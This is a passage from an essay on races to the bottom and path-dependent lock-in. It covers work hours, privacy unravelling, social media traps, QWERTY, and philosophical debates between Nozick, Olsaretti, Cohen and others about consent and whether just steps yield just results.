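In 1969, shortly after a hockey stick injured the brain of the Boston player Teddy Green, *Newsweek* reported that players would not start wearing helmets by individual choice. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, opens with that report. Some players were vain, some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared that opponents would laugh at them. tutor2u's *In Praise of Thomas Schelling* quotes one player as saying, "I don't because the other guys don't". Yet when players vote in secret, they almost always favor a rule requiring helmets, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005).

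Only the worry about disadvantage makes this a race. If playing without a helmet helps slightly, a player gains an edge by taking his off, but once everyone else does the same, he loses the edge and keeps the danger. A rule requiring helmets would have to stay in force, because each player would always be tempted to take his off again. Fear of ridicule is easier to overcome, because nobody laughs at helmets once most players wear them, and the league could then drop the rule.

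In *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, Akerlof (1976) describes a race in which people overwork to show what kind of worker they are. The workers share the output of a production line, and employers can't tell hard workers from easygoing ones. Suppose a hard worker adds $120 a day to the output, an easygoing one adds $80, and nine in ten workers are hard workers. Everyone then earns $116 a day.

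A rival firm then opens a slightly faster line. Suppose, for simplicity, that the speed adds nothing to output, but the discomfort is as bad as losing $2 a day for a hard worker and $9 for an easygoing one. If only hard workers come, the new line pays $120, which is worth $118 to them, so they move. The easygoing workers stay at first, because the new line would be worth only $111 to them. But once the hard workers have left, the old line pays only $80, so the easygoing workers soon follow, and another firm speeds up again. The race ends when the discomfort is as bad as losing $10 for a hard worker and $45 for an easygoing one, because the easygoing workers would then rather stay on a slow line of their own. Hard workers end up with the equivalent of $110 and easygoing ones with $80, although both started with $116.

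In a survey of research on work incentives, Rebitzer and Taylor explain that every firm would make more profit if they all slowed down together. But no single firm can easily escape the race by slowing down alone, because it would attract too many easygoing workers.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, looked for such a race at two large American law firms. Partners in these firms share the profits, so they want to promote only associates (salaried junior lawyers) who will keep working hard as partners, and they treated long hours as a sign of motivation. Most surveyed associates said they would prefer shorter hours with correspondingly lower pay, but their willingness to cut their hours depended on how long other associates worked. These findings fit Akerlof's model well, though they come from only two firms and rely on what associates said they would accept.

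It also fits a simpler explanation, that associates work long hours because they are competing for promotion and the extra work is useful to the firm. Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019), in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, tested whether competition can lengthen hours when workers have nothing to signal. They paid students $25 to try out a tablet program in rooms of four. Each student had to work for 10 minutes and could stay for up to 40. On fixed pay, 7% stayed the full 40 minutes. When the most productive student in each room would win another $30, 55% did. If four equally able students all stay to the end, each has a one-in-four chance of winning, the same as if they had all left after 10 minutes.

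But paying students for each unit of output, at a similar cost to the employer, produced about as much work as the $30 prize. So the longer hours didn't require rivalry, and the experiment doesn't show whether the students would have preferred no prize.

Races can also stop well short of the bottom. In a study of managers' hours, the management professor Wayne Eastman found that people worked substantially longer than they would otherwise have chosen because of how long others worked. Most of his respondents said they would feel funny working less than their colleagues, but they cited family time and "other things in life" as reasons not to work beyond 50 hours a week.

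### When silence becomes a bad sign

Sometimes people give up privacy. Imagine five drivers who cost their insurer $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges each the average, $600. It then offers a tracking device that reveals how safely a person drives, and charges anyone who accepts it exactly what she costs. Each driver would pay $50 a year to avoid being tracked.

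The two safest drivers accept at once, since even with the loss of privacy they are better off than at $600. The remaining three cost $800 on average, so the insurer raises their premium to $800. The middle driver would have refused while the premium was $600, but she now accepts, at a total cost to her of $650. The premium for the last two rises to $900, and the $800 driver accepts. The insurer can then work out that the only driver without a tracker costs $1,000, even though she has refused every offer.

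Economists call this unravelling. It differs from the bakers' race because some people gain. The safest driver now pays $200 and loses $50 worth of privacy, for a total of $250 instead of $600. But trackers raise the average cost, including lost privacy, from $600 to $640, so drivers who had to decide whether to allow them before knowing how safely they drove would expect to lose. That would change if trackers made people drive more carefully.

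Unravelling can also stop partway. If each driver valued her privacy at $150, the $800 driver would rather pay the $900 premium than reveal her record, and the insurer couldn't tell her from the $1,000 driver. The insurer can also infer less from a driver's silence when it has an innocent explanation, such as never having heard of the offer.

### A platform that many users would pay to lose

It is hard to observe whether people in a race would prefer that nobody had taken part. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tried to measure this for TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), through experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

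Bursztyn and colleagues asked students how much money they would need to turn off their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform. The researchers would later pick an amount at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less, so a student who overstated her price could miss an offer she wanted. They then asked for her price if all the other participants at her university got a similar offer. Finally, they asked whether she would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants to leave the platform, including her. According to their 2023 draft, they promised to carry out this larger deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

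Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these results for current users:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others also get an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

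These questions match the comparisons in the bakers' table. An average TikTok user gains $55 by staying on the platform when everyone else is there, but she is $24 worse off than if no one on campus used it. If a campus without TikTok is set at $0, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her, and being the only one off it is worth −$79. She stays because it is the less bad of her two options.

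Nonusers disliked the platforms even more, and 83% of them would pay something for everyone to leave TikTok, while 56% would for Instagram. Users who wanted a campus-wide deactivation most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. Only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without map apps, which suggests that the students weren't just expressing a general dislike of phones.

The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average user would pay only $6 for a month without the platform on campus and a little over half wouldn't pay at all. Wanting a month without a platform is also different from wanting it never to have existed. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for the month, only 33% preferred a world without TikTok when asked directly. For Instagram, the share rose from 46% to 57%. The students also had to imagine a deactivation that might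 never happen. In the 2023 draft, they put the chance of one at about 45% for Instagram, although those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

The draft also reports surveys of American consumers about other products. Among people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex for themselves, 44% would rather live in a world without such brands. Among iPhone owners, 91% would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. Respondents had no money at stake, so the surveys are weaker evidence than the experiments.

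### Governments competing for firms

Governments may weaken their labor rules to attract foreign firms. If neighboring countries do so first, a government that keeps strict rules risks losing new factories to them. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that when other countries cut their labor standards, a country tends to cut its own. The link was clearer for enforcement than for the laws themselves, perhaps because a government can send out fewer inspectors without a vote. An earlier version, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), covered 148 developing countries and found that competition was strongest where standards were already low.

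This shows that countries' standards move together, but not that they fall, since the same link would appear if countries copied one another's improvements. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) studied 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002 and found that those exporting to places with strong legal protection for collective labor rights tended to have stricter labor laws themselves, though the link was weaker for actual practice. Trade can therefore raise standards as well as lower them, depending partly on whether a country is trying to match its rivals or please its customers.

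Even where a race does happen, the governments that agree to each step aren't the people who work under the weaker rules. A factory worker may have had no say in the deal that brought the factory to her town.

### Whether the late steps are voluntary

Nobody would say that the first baker to open on a Sunday had to do it, since she would have had 100 if she stayed closed and 103 if she opened. The last baker might well say that she had no choice, because she would have had 79 if she stayed closed and 88 if she opened.

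The philosopher Robert Nozick would have disagreed with her. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that a person's choice is still voluntary when other people's actions limit her options, if they had a right to act as they did. He imagined 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each person is. The most desirable woman and man marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last woman and man can marry only each other or nobody. The other fifty people's choices have narrowed their options, but those people had a right to choose as they did, so Nozick thought that if the last two marry, they do so voluntarily. By the same reasoning, the last baker opens voluntarily, because her rivals had a right to open.

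Serena Olsaretti, another political philosopher, thinks this confuses whether a person chose voluntarily with whether someone else acted wrongly. On her view, a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, however that came about. She imagines a woman who is free to leave her city but stays because she would die in the surrounding desert. Her choice to stay is not voluntary, even if no one put the desert there. Another woman can't leave her city because an electric fence surrounds it, but she has everything she wants there and wouldn't leave anyway. She stays voluntarily, because the lack of alternatives isn't her reason for staying.

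Olsaretti seems right that these are separate questions, since it would be strange if the first woman's reason for staying depended on who had made the desert. But her view doesn't make every late step in a race involuntary. She judges whether an option is acceptable by an objective standard, so disliking it doesn't make it unacceptable. If a week worth 79 still gives the last baker a decent living, she opens voluntarily. If she needs 85 to keep the shop and has no other way to support herself, her opening isn't voluntary. An associate who could leave for a well-paid job with shorter hours stays voluntarily, even if she hates her hours. A student who stays on TikTok to avoid an unpleasant month probably does so voluntarily too.

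This means two people can take the same step on the same terms, but only the first does so voluntarily. The difference comes from what other people did in between.

An involuntary agreement may still be valid. Suppose the last baker hires an assistant for Sundays because she would otherwise lose her shop. If her consent were void, the assistant would have no claim to his wages, although he did nothing wrong. She would also find it harder to hire the help she needs. The patient whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death raises the same difficulty. It seems better to treat these agreements as binding, even if, as Peter argues, they don't show that anyone accepted the conditions behind them.

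Consent is more doubtful when the person who wants it has deliberately made refusal worse. Bursztyn and colleagues point out in their 2023 draft that companies can profit by making it worse not to use their product. Their example is the green bubble that marks messages between iPhones and other phones, which reportedly embarrasses some teenagers who don't own an iPhone. On Nozick's view, this is wrong only if the company had no right to color the messages as it likes, and it probably does. But a company that creates the embarrassment can't fairly cite the resulting sales as proof that people are glad the product exists. The 2026 brief argues for restricting design features that increase the fear of being left out, which would leave people free to use the platforms.

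### Who gains from the race

The example so far leaves out the bakers' customers. Suppose the four bakers stay closed on Sundays but cut their prices. The table stays the same, except that the 12 is now the money each baker gives up by charging less. Each baker is still better off cutting her price whatever the others do, and all four still fall from 100 to 88, but their customers save a total of 48 on the same bread. All four bakers would welcome an agreement to keep prices up, but in most countries it would be an illegal cartel.

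A race can therefore leave every participant worse off and still be a good thing. To judge a race, we have to say whose outcome we are judging. The participants' votes aren't enough, because the bakers would all vote to stop a price war, just as the hockey players voted to stop their race. Similarly, in Nagler's model of products that harm people who don't buy them, a beneficial effect on competition can outweigh the direct harm.

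Sunday opening is harder to judge than the price war. Unlike lost money, the bakers' lost rest doesn't go to anyone else, but people who work all week may be glad to buy fresh bread on Sunday. Banning Sunday opening, as all four bakers want, could therefore leave the town worse off.

The two explanations of lawyers' hours also have different implications for a cap on everyone's hours. If the extra hours only show partners which associates are hard workers, much of the time is wasted, and clients might lose very little under a cap. If the hours produce useful work, the firm and its clients would lose some of that work. In the tablet experiment, the prize reduced the employer's cost per unit of output by over 30%, so the employer had good reason to like the race whether or not the students did.

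The drivers would disagree about a law banning the insurer's trackers. It would save the $1,000 driver $400 a year but leave the safest driver $350 worse off, even after counting the privacy she would get back.

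## Incremental lock-in: when early steps remove later choices

The four bakers could undo their race by all agreeing to close on Sundays again. Some sequences of steps are much harder to reverse, because early choices leave people who choose later without a good alternative. This can happen even if nobody's choice takes anything away from anyone else.

### Arthur's model

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. A telephone, for example, is more useful when more people have one, and engineers learn to build better aircraft by watching the first ones fly.

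Suppose, to adapt Arthur's figures, that each person owns an old machine worth 5 to her. The machines wear out one at a time, and each owner must then replace hers with technology A or technology B. A is worth 10 + 0.1n to a newcomer if the n adopters before her all chose A, and B is worth 8 + 0.2n if they all chose B.

| Earlier adopters | A, if they all chose A | B, if they all chose A | B, if they all chose B |
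| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 50 | 15 | 8 | 18 |
| 99 | 19.9 | 8 | 27.8 |

Suppose people choose in turn between two options, A and B, and each option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. The first person chooses A because its value to her is 10, while B's is 8. For the second person, A is worth 10.1 and B, which nobody has used, is still worth 8, so she also chooses A, as does everyone after her. But B would have improved faster. The twenty-second adopter gets 12.1 from A and would have got 12.2 from B if the previous twenty-one people had chosen it. The hundredth gets 19.9 from A and would have got 27.8 from B if everyone before her had chosen it.

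No step in this sequence makes anyone worse off. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early version of the model, has both technologies replace an outmoded one, and here even the first adopter goes from 5 to 10. The telescoping argument is therefore right that everyone ends up better off than at the start. The loss appears only when we compare the result with a path nobody took, as Kahn did when he wondered what better-funded railways might have achieved.

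Choosing B from the start wouldn't have been better for everyone either. If a hundred people had all chosen B, the first twenty would have had 21 less between them and the last seventy-nine would have had 316 more. B gives a higher total only if more than 41 people adopt. People who knew the queue would be long, but didn't know their places in it, would want everyone to choose B, though the woman at the front has no reason to agree unless someone pays her.

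Paying her and the next few people to choose B costs little. The first ten adopters of B need a total subsidy of 11 to match the 10 that each could get from A if no one had adopted it yet, and after that people choose B without a subsidy. But once fifty people have chosen A, getting B started takes a subsidy of 126, spread over thirty-five adopters. If the subsidy runs out halfway, it has no lasting effect, because the next person chooses A.

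In another version of the model, people have different tastes and arrive in random order. In Puffert's example in *Path Dependence*, half prefer A by 2 and half prefer B by 2, and each adoption adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even the people who like B get more from A, so nobody chooses B again. One technology will almost certainly get that far ahead eventually, but which one depends on who arrives early.

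Liebowitz and Margolis object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that people in real markets look ahead, and that someone may own the better technology. The owner of B could pay the first ten adopters the 11 they need and recover the money later. The hundredth adopter would get 27.8 from B but only 10 from an unused A, so the owner could charge her up to 17.8.

This would get B adopted, but it might not help the adopters. If the owner charged as much as she could, each adopter would be left with 10, less than everyone except the first would have got from A. If A had an owner too, the two owners would compete for early adopters by offering them better terms. But as Liebowitz and Margolis explain, the owners would recover the cost of those offers from later adopters.

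### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous supposed example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the printer Christopher Sholes developed the layout while trying to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873, but the United States probably had only about 5,000 of the machines at the start of the 1880s.

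Touch typing appeared late in that decade, and its teachers used Remington's keyboard. Offices then bought that keyboard because trained typists knew it, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Retraining was hard for typists, but manufacturers could change their layouts cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 Remington's main rivals began offering QWERTY too.

David thought the industry had settled on the wrong system. August Dvorak had designed another keyboard layout in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s seemed to show that retraining typists to use it would pay for itself within ten days.

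Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse. They tracked down the Navy report and described it in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996). In the report, fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster, while eighteen who had more training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the QWERTY group's first four tests with its last four, which hid some of the QWERTY group's improvement. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment.

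A government test in the 1950s had the opposite result. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice at four hours a day to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they had on QWERTY. When they continued practising alongside ten equally skilled QWERTY typists, the QWERTY group improved faster.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, employers with large typing pools would hardly have turned it down. David's explanation was that employers have little reason to pay for a skill that typists can take to another job. But if retraining pays for itself in ten days, an employer profits even from a typist who leaves after two months. His explanation works better if the advantage is small.

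Dvorak's speed advantage over QWERTY is probably small. Puffert reports that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put it at two to six percent at most, while the design expert Donald Norman estimates about ten. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and then makes a full-time typist 5% faster. She would save about 0.4 hours a day and need roughly a year to recover the time spent retraining, so an employer might reasonably refuse to provide it. A beginner has no old habits to unlearn, so if every office had Dvorak keyboards, she could learn that layout from the start and be 5% faster for her whole career. It can therefore make sense for every trained typist to stay with QWERTY, even though each new generation that learns it types a little more slowly as a result.

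Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, dispute that QWERTY was an accident. On Sholes's machine, neighboring arms jammed when their letters came together in a word. They counted such pairs in a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain and found 146 with QWERTY but 2,358 with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was therefore an excellent design for an 1870s typewriter. This counts against David's account of how QWERTY arose, but not against lock-in, because Arthur thought lock-in most often involved a technology that suited early conditions and stayed in use after they changed.

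Galbraith and Kay's other evidence is a bigger problem for David. Computer users can now rearrange their keys with free software, and hardly any abandon QWERTY. They would still have to retrain their fingers, but their choice suggests they don't expect to gain much. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). The participants hadn't spent years getting used to a product, though, so this is weaker evidence about keyboards.

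Puffert thinks Britain's coal wagons are a stronger case than QWERTY. Well into the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons that mostly belonged to other companies, including the mines. The economic historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and the law required them either to carry the old wagons at fixed rates or to compensate their owners. The old wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

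If Scott is right, a change that would have benefited the country as a whole wasn't profitable for the railways that had to make it. Liebowitz and Margolis say that people who know of a worthwhile improvement will pay to bring it about, but this depends on whether they can keep enough of the gain. Another historian has argued that small wagons suited coal buyers, and Puffert admits that nobody has shown the legal changes would have been worth their cost. So the wagons show how a bad arrangement can last, but they may not show that anyone could have fixed it sooner at a reasonable cost.

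### Costs of leaving and lost alternatives

Early steps can make an arrangement expensive to leave even when the alternative still exists. Spain's traditional railway tracks are a different width from those in France, which makes cross-border traffic more expensive. Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting them. In such cases we can ask whether the change is worth the money and who should pay.

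At other times the alternative disappears. Some farmers would like to control pests with insects that eat them, but pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields often makes this impossible. A farmer whose neighbours all spray can't solve the problem by spending more on his own land. He could use the method again if his neighbours stopped spraying, but some losses are permanent, such as a language whose last speaker has died. Skills can also disappear if people stop practising them, for example because AI does the work.

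Whether an early step can be reversed affects what people accept when they take it. Someone who buys a car while the trains keep running can change her mind later for the price of a ticket. If the line closes because she and her neighbours bought cars, she can't go back to taking the train. Compensation can make her as well off as before in other ways without restoring that choice.

### Whether later approval ratifies the result

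Early steps can also change the preferences by which people judge the result. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, calls such preferences adaptive because they adjust to what the fox can get. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that this happens unconsciously, in response to the discomfort of wanting something he can't have. *Sour Grapes* (2016) concludes that the fox's not wanting the grapes can't easily justify keeping them from him, since he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them.

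Suppose a town loses its trams as residents buy cars one at a time. If asked at the start, 70% would have said they wanted to keep the trams. Thirty years later, 80% say they prefer the town without trams. This later preference may not mean that the residents have ratified the change.

Their answers could have several explanations, though. Some residents may have learned that they enjoy driving more than they expected, which is a good reason to change their minds. Others, like the fox, may have only stopped wanting what they couldn't have. Offering to bring back the trams at no cost would be one way to tell them apart, because the second group would probably want trams again, while the first would say no. The poll also leaves out people who hated the change so much that they moved away.

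The preface to Elster's book points out that if people's preferences adapt without limit, whatever we do will satisfy them. If the residents would have been just as pleased to keep the trams, their approval gives us no reason to think that losing them was better. Their approval can still be sincere. A mother can be glad that she had her son and know that she would have been equally glad to have a different child a year later. Her love for him is real, but it isn't evidence that having a child when she did was the better choice.

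Approving of something afterward, even when well informed, is different from consenting to it. If a friend takes your car without asking and you later tell him you don't mind, you give up your complaint against him. But he still took it without permission, and he was lucky you didn't need it.

Later approval can sometimes authorise a deal. If an art dealer buys a painting in your name without asking you, you can accept the purchase, and it becomes yours. Your acceptance counts because you could have refused. The residents of the town can't undo the last thirty years of change, so their approval can't authorise it in this way. Each resident can give up her own complaint about the trams, but not that of a neighbour who still misses them or one who has moved away.

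### Consent that is too costly to withdraw

Suppose a woman in a small town signs up for a payment app that saves her $1 a week. She can close her account at any time. Her neighbours sign up too, and as fewer people use cash, the local shops stop accepting it. She can still close her account, but she would then have to shop in another town, which would cost her $50 a week in time and travel.

Her original consent was valid, and she hasn't withdrawn it. What the shops did later doesn't make the company's earlier use of her data wrong. If a court declared her consent void and closed her account, she would be the one who had to travel.

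But her staying is now much weaker evidence that she likes the terms. When she could easily pay cash, she kept the app because she liked its terms. Now she would stay even if the company charged her $49 a week. She would have to accept the new fee, and the company might point out that she was free to leave. But when she signed up, leaving would have cost her only $1 a week, and that was her main protection against a bad deal. A legal right to withdraw now protects her only against terms worse than an hour's drive to another shop.

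The same thing can happen in Arthur's model if someone acquires technology A after a hundred people have adopted it. The next person would get 20 from A and 8 from B, so the new owner can charge her up to 12. If the owner charges the full 12, she is left with 8, less than the first adopter had, although A is now twice as good.

If the company paid the shops to stop taking cash, then, as with the green message bubbles, it can't fairly treat her staying as approval. If the shops stopped because their customers preferred the app, the company has done nothing wrong so far. Even then, her accepting the $49 fee doesn't show that the fee is fair. We would have to judge that some other way, as we would the price of water at the only well in a desert.

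### People who arrive after the steps are complete

The woman with the payment app took at least one of the steps that led to her situation, but many people take none of the steps that lead to theirs. David describes keyboard users as "free to choose" but bound by circumstances "in which neither they nor their interests figured". More than half of the world's railway lines have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because the engineer George Stephenson kept the width he knew from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. Puffert reports that many railway engineers would choose wider tracks today if they could start again, but don't think the benefit is worth the cost of conversion.

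These latecomers did not agree to each step. Children born in a town without trams have not accepted the result either, but some adults who move there may have. An adult who knows what the town is like and has other good places to live is like the foreigner in Hume's essay who settles in a country knowing its laws.

But to show that the earlier residents wronged her, the child has to argue that they should have left her something better. It isn't enough that nobody asked her, because nobody would have asked her if the town had kept its trams either. Every generation inherits languages, laws and streets that it didn't choose, including the ones it is glad to have.

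Such a claim depends partly on what the early adopters could have known. Many early railway builders only wanted to serve local traffic and didn't foresee that their lines would join into national networks, so it would be harsh to blame them for choosing different track widths. But suppose the first ten adopters in Arthur's model know that ninety more people will follow. If everyone chose B instead of A, these ten would be worse off by 15.5 in total, while everyone from the twenty-second adopter on would be better off, by 316 altogether. If the first ten refuse to start with B, the later adopters seem to have a reasonable complaint, at least if the early ones could easily bear the loss.

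The later adopters might have been happy to make up the 15.5, but they may not have been born yet, which Liebowitz and Margolis mention as one reason a market might take a worse path. An owner who expects to charge the later adopters can act in their place, but nobody owns a language or a town's way of life. In *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) say that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes lack empirical support in private markets, and that less is known about other settings.

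Over several generations, it also becomes harder to say who has lost anything. Parfit asked how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. These inventions changed where people lived and whom they met, and so which children they had. If a town had kept its trams for a century, almost none of the people who live there now would exist. A resident who has a good life therefore can't say she would have been better off with the trams. Different people might have lived there and had better lives, but anyone who regrets the loss of the trams for that reason has to explain why without pointing to a resident whom it made worse off.

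## Whether fair steps guarantee a just result: Nozick, Cohen and Rawls

Someone could call the loss of the trams unjust without pointing to a resident it made worse off. Robert Nozick would have asked which step was unjust. In his view, if the town started with a just distribution of property and every resident bought her car honestly, nobody could object to the result on grounds of justice. In *Distributive Justice* (Nozick 1974), a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he wrote, "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just."

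### What the principle covers

In Nozick's theory, people can legitimately come to own something only by taking what nobody owns, within limits, or by getting it from someone who is entitled to it, through a gift or voluntary exchange. Taking something by force, theft or fraud doesn't entitle them to it. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they have, whether or not the shares are equal or match what people need or deserve.

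Nozick compares just steps to the rules of logic. If you start from true statements and use only valid rules, your conclusion is true however long the argument is. This guarantee requires every step to preserve truth completely. If each step had an independent 99.9% chance of preserving it, a thousand steps would have only about a 37% chance of all doing so. Similarly, if each honest sale made a society very slightly less just, enough of them could make it unjust. Nozick can rule this out because he thinks justice in property depends only on whether people are entitled to what they own, and an honest sale leaves both buyer and seller fully entitled to what they receive.

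Nozick's principle applies only to what actually happened. A thief's victims could have chosen to give him their money, but that doesn't entitle him to what he stole. Nozick accepts that past theft and conquest may call for correction, and says he knows of no thorough account of how to do it. So even if his principle is true, it doesn't show that the distribution of property in any actual country is just.

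It also differs from the telescoping argument, which assumes that no step makes anyone worse off. *Nozick's Entitlement Theory of Justice* points out that we may assume people don't injure themselves by trading voluntarily, but there is no guarantee that they don't injure others. Nozick doesn't need that guarantee, because he could agree that Ithaca's drivers made the remaining train passengers worse off and still say that the line's closure was just.

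### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

Nozick's best-known argument for the principle lets his opponents choose the starting point. Suppose they choose equal shares, and call this distribution D1. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every ticket to his team's home games. People happily drop the quarter into a box with his name on it. A million people come during the season, so he collects $250,000 and is now richer than anyone else. Call the new distribution D2. The argument that D2 is just goes roughly like this:

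1. In D1, everyone is entitled to what they have.
2. People may spend or give away what they are entitled to as they like.
3. Each of the million spectators freely gives Chamberlain 25 cents.
4. Nobody else had a claim to that money beforehand, and everybody else still has their own share afterwards.
5. A transfer between two people can't give a third person a claim to the money if he had none before.
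6. So Chamberlain is entitled to the $250,000, and D2 is just.

An egalitarian can deny the second premise. Nozick lets her decide how much each person gets in D1, but he assumes that people then own their shares outright. She might have given out the shares on the condition that the government taxes high incomes. The spectators can be entitled to their money without being entitled to make Chamberlain $250,000 richer, just as a tenant can be entitled to live in a flat but not to sublet it. A 40% tax would leave him with $150,000 and return $100,000 to everyone else.

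Nozick asks what the shares in D1 were for if people can't do anything with them. But under the tax, the spectators can still buy tickets and watch Chamberlain play. The argument is much stronger against someone who wants shares to stay exactly equal. She would have to stop people from making ordinary purchases and gifts, or keep taking things back afterwards, and Nozick is right that this would mean continually interfering in people's lives.

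### Whether anyone had to agree to the result

Each spectator agreed to pay for her own ticket, but none agreed to D2. If Nozick is right, this isn't grounds for complaint, because nobody had a claim over the distribution as a whole that they would have had to waive. Similarly, your neighbor doesn't need your consent to paint his fence green, because it's his fence. Nozick could give the same reply to the villager who objects that the residents never decided to end the village, since they owned only their own houses.

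Requiring everyone's consent to D2 would also be odd, because one person who hated basketball could then stop a million others from spending a quarter each. Keeping D1 would presumably need everyone's consent too, and the spectators who want to see Chamberlain play might refuse.

Nozick's own defense of the state depends on this point. Earlier in the book, he imagines people without a government hiring private agencies to protect them. One agency becomes dominant and eventually turns into a minimal state, although nobody set out to create one. If large outcomes needed separate consent, this state wouldn't have it.

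However, Nozick's critics dispute his assumption that nobody has a claim over the whole pattern. Rabinowitz observes in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* that Nozick bases people's rights on our beliefs about problems between two people in a state of nature, where resources are plentiful and there are no institutions. If one man hands another an apple there, it seems clear that nobody else has a say. We can't assume the same, without argument, of a million payments in a society where land and jobs are scarce. That would be inferring something about the whole from its parts, just as we would be if we inferred that people consented to the result because they consented to each step.

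### Buying every well

Nozick himself limits what honest steps can lead to. Later in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (Nozick 1974), he adopts a condition from John Locke, which he calls the Lockean proviso. Someone who takes an unowned thing doesn't gain full ownership of it if losing the use of it leaves other people worse off, unless he compensates them. For example, nobody may claim all the drinkable water in the world.

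Nozick adds that nobody may buy the whole supply either. He imagines someone who makes secret bids to all the owners of a substance at the same time. Each owner sells because he thinks he can easily buy more from the others. Every owner came by his supply legitimately and sold it willingly, but Nozick says the combination of these acts violates the proviso. He also applies the proviso to a man whose well is the only one in a desert that hasn't dried up. The man did nothing wrong, but he may not charge whatever he likes for the water. Nozick says this would be different if the well had survived because of precautions the man took.

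This looks like an exception to the principle that just steps lead to just results. Nozick replies that each owner's title to his water already excludes selling it into a monopoly that violates the proviso, so such a sale is not a just step.

That saves the principle but makes it much less useful. Suppose ten people each own a well and all sell to the same secret buyer at noon. Each sale looks like an ordinary sale of one well, and none is the last, so we have to look at their combined effect to find out whether they were just. If "just step" partly means "step that doesn't contribute to a forbidden result", we can no longer show that a result is permissible by checking the steps one at a time. *The Lockean Proviso* goes further and argues that the proviso seriously conflicts with the rest of Nozick's theory.

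Nozick says the proviso concerns how people's acts affect others, not who ends up with what. A researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms controls the whole supply of something others need to stay alive, as the water monopolist does. But he doesn't violate the proviso, because he hasn't deprived anyone of anything they would otherwise have had. Nozick seems right about this, but we still have to compare the combined effect of the acts with what would have happened without them.

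The people who now have to buy water from the monopolist never agreed to the ten sales. Nozick can't reply that they had no claim and so their agreement wasn't needed, because the proviso gives them a claim not to fall below a certain level.

Nozick sets the proviso's baseline very low. Suppose a household would have a standard of living of 10 if nobody could own wells and everyone had to share the natural springs. With ten competing well owners, it has 50. The monopolist then buys all the wells and raises the price until the household has 15. It has lost 35 but is still above 10. Nozick mentions a weaker version of the proviso that would only limit the monopolist's prices, and it would allow this as long as the household didn't fall below 10. The proviso wouldn't help Neeman's workers, who lose a union that raised their wages, or the people of Ithaca. Nozick also points out that buying up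 a scarce good drives up the price of what remains, and he believes that a free market would never actually violate the proviso.

### Power over people who never bought a ticket

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, replied to Nozick in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (Cohen 1995). One of his objections is that the spectators may not foresee the power they are giving Chamberlain. Each spectator asks whether the game is worth a quarter, but may not consider whether she wants to live in a society where one man is so much richer than everyone else.

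Cohen also thinks that mistakes can make a result unjust even if everyone behaves well. Suppose I sell you a diamond very cheaply because we both think it is glass. If you later find out what it is and keep it anyway, few people would say the result is fully just. Nozick could reply that a sale isn't a just step if both sides are mistaken about what is being sold. But that reply doesn't apply to the spectators, who know what they are buying and are mistaken only about what a million purchases will do.

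Cohen's objection doesn't depend on the spectators being ignorant of the outcome, because they might still pay if they knew it. Suppose they know that Chamberlain will use his money to buy up local businesses, and that this will harm each spectator more than the basketball benefits her. Each will still pay because her own quarter adds almost nothing to the harm, like the workers who each sign away their union membership for a dollar.

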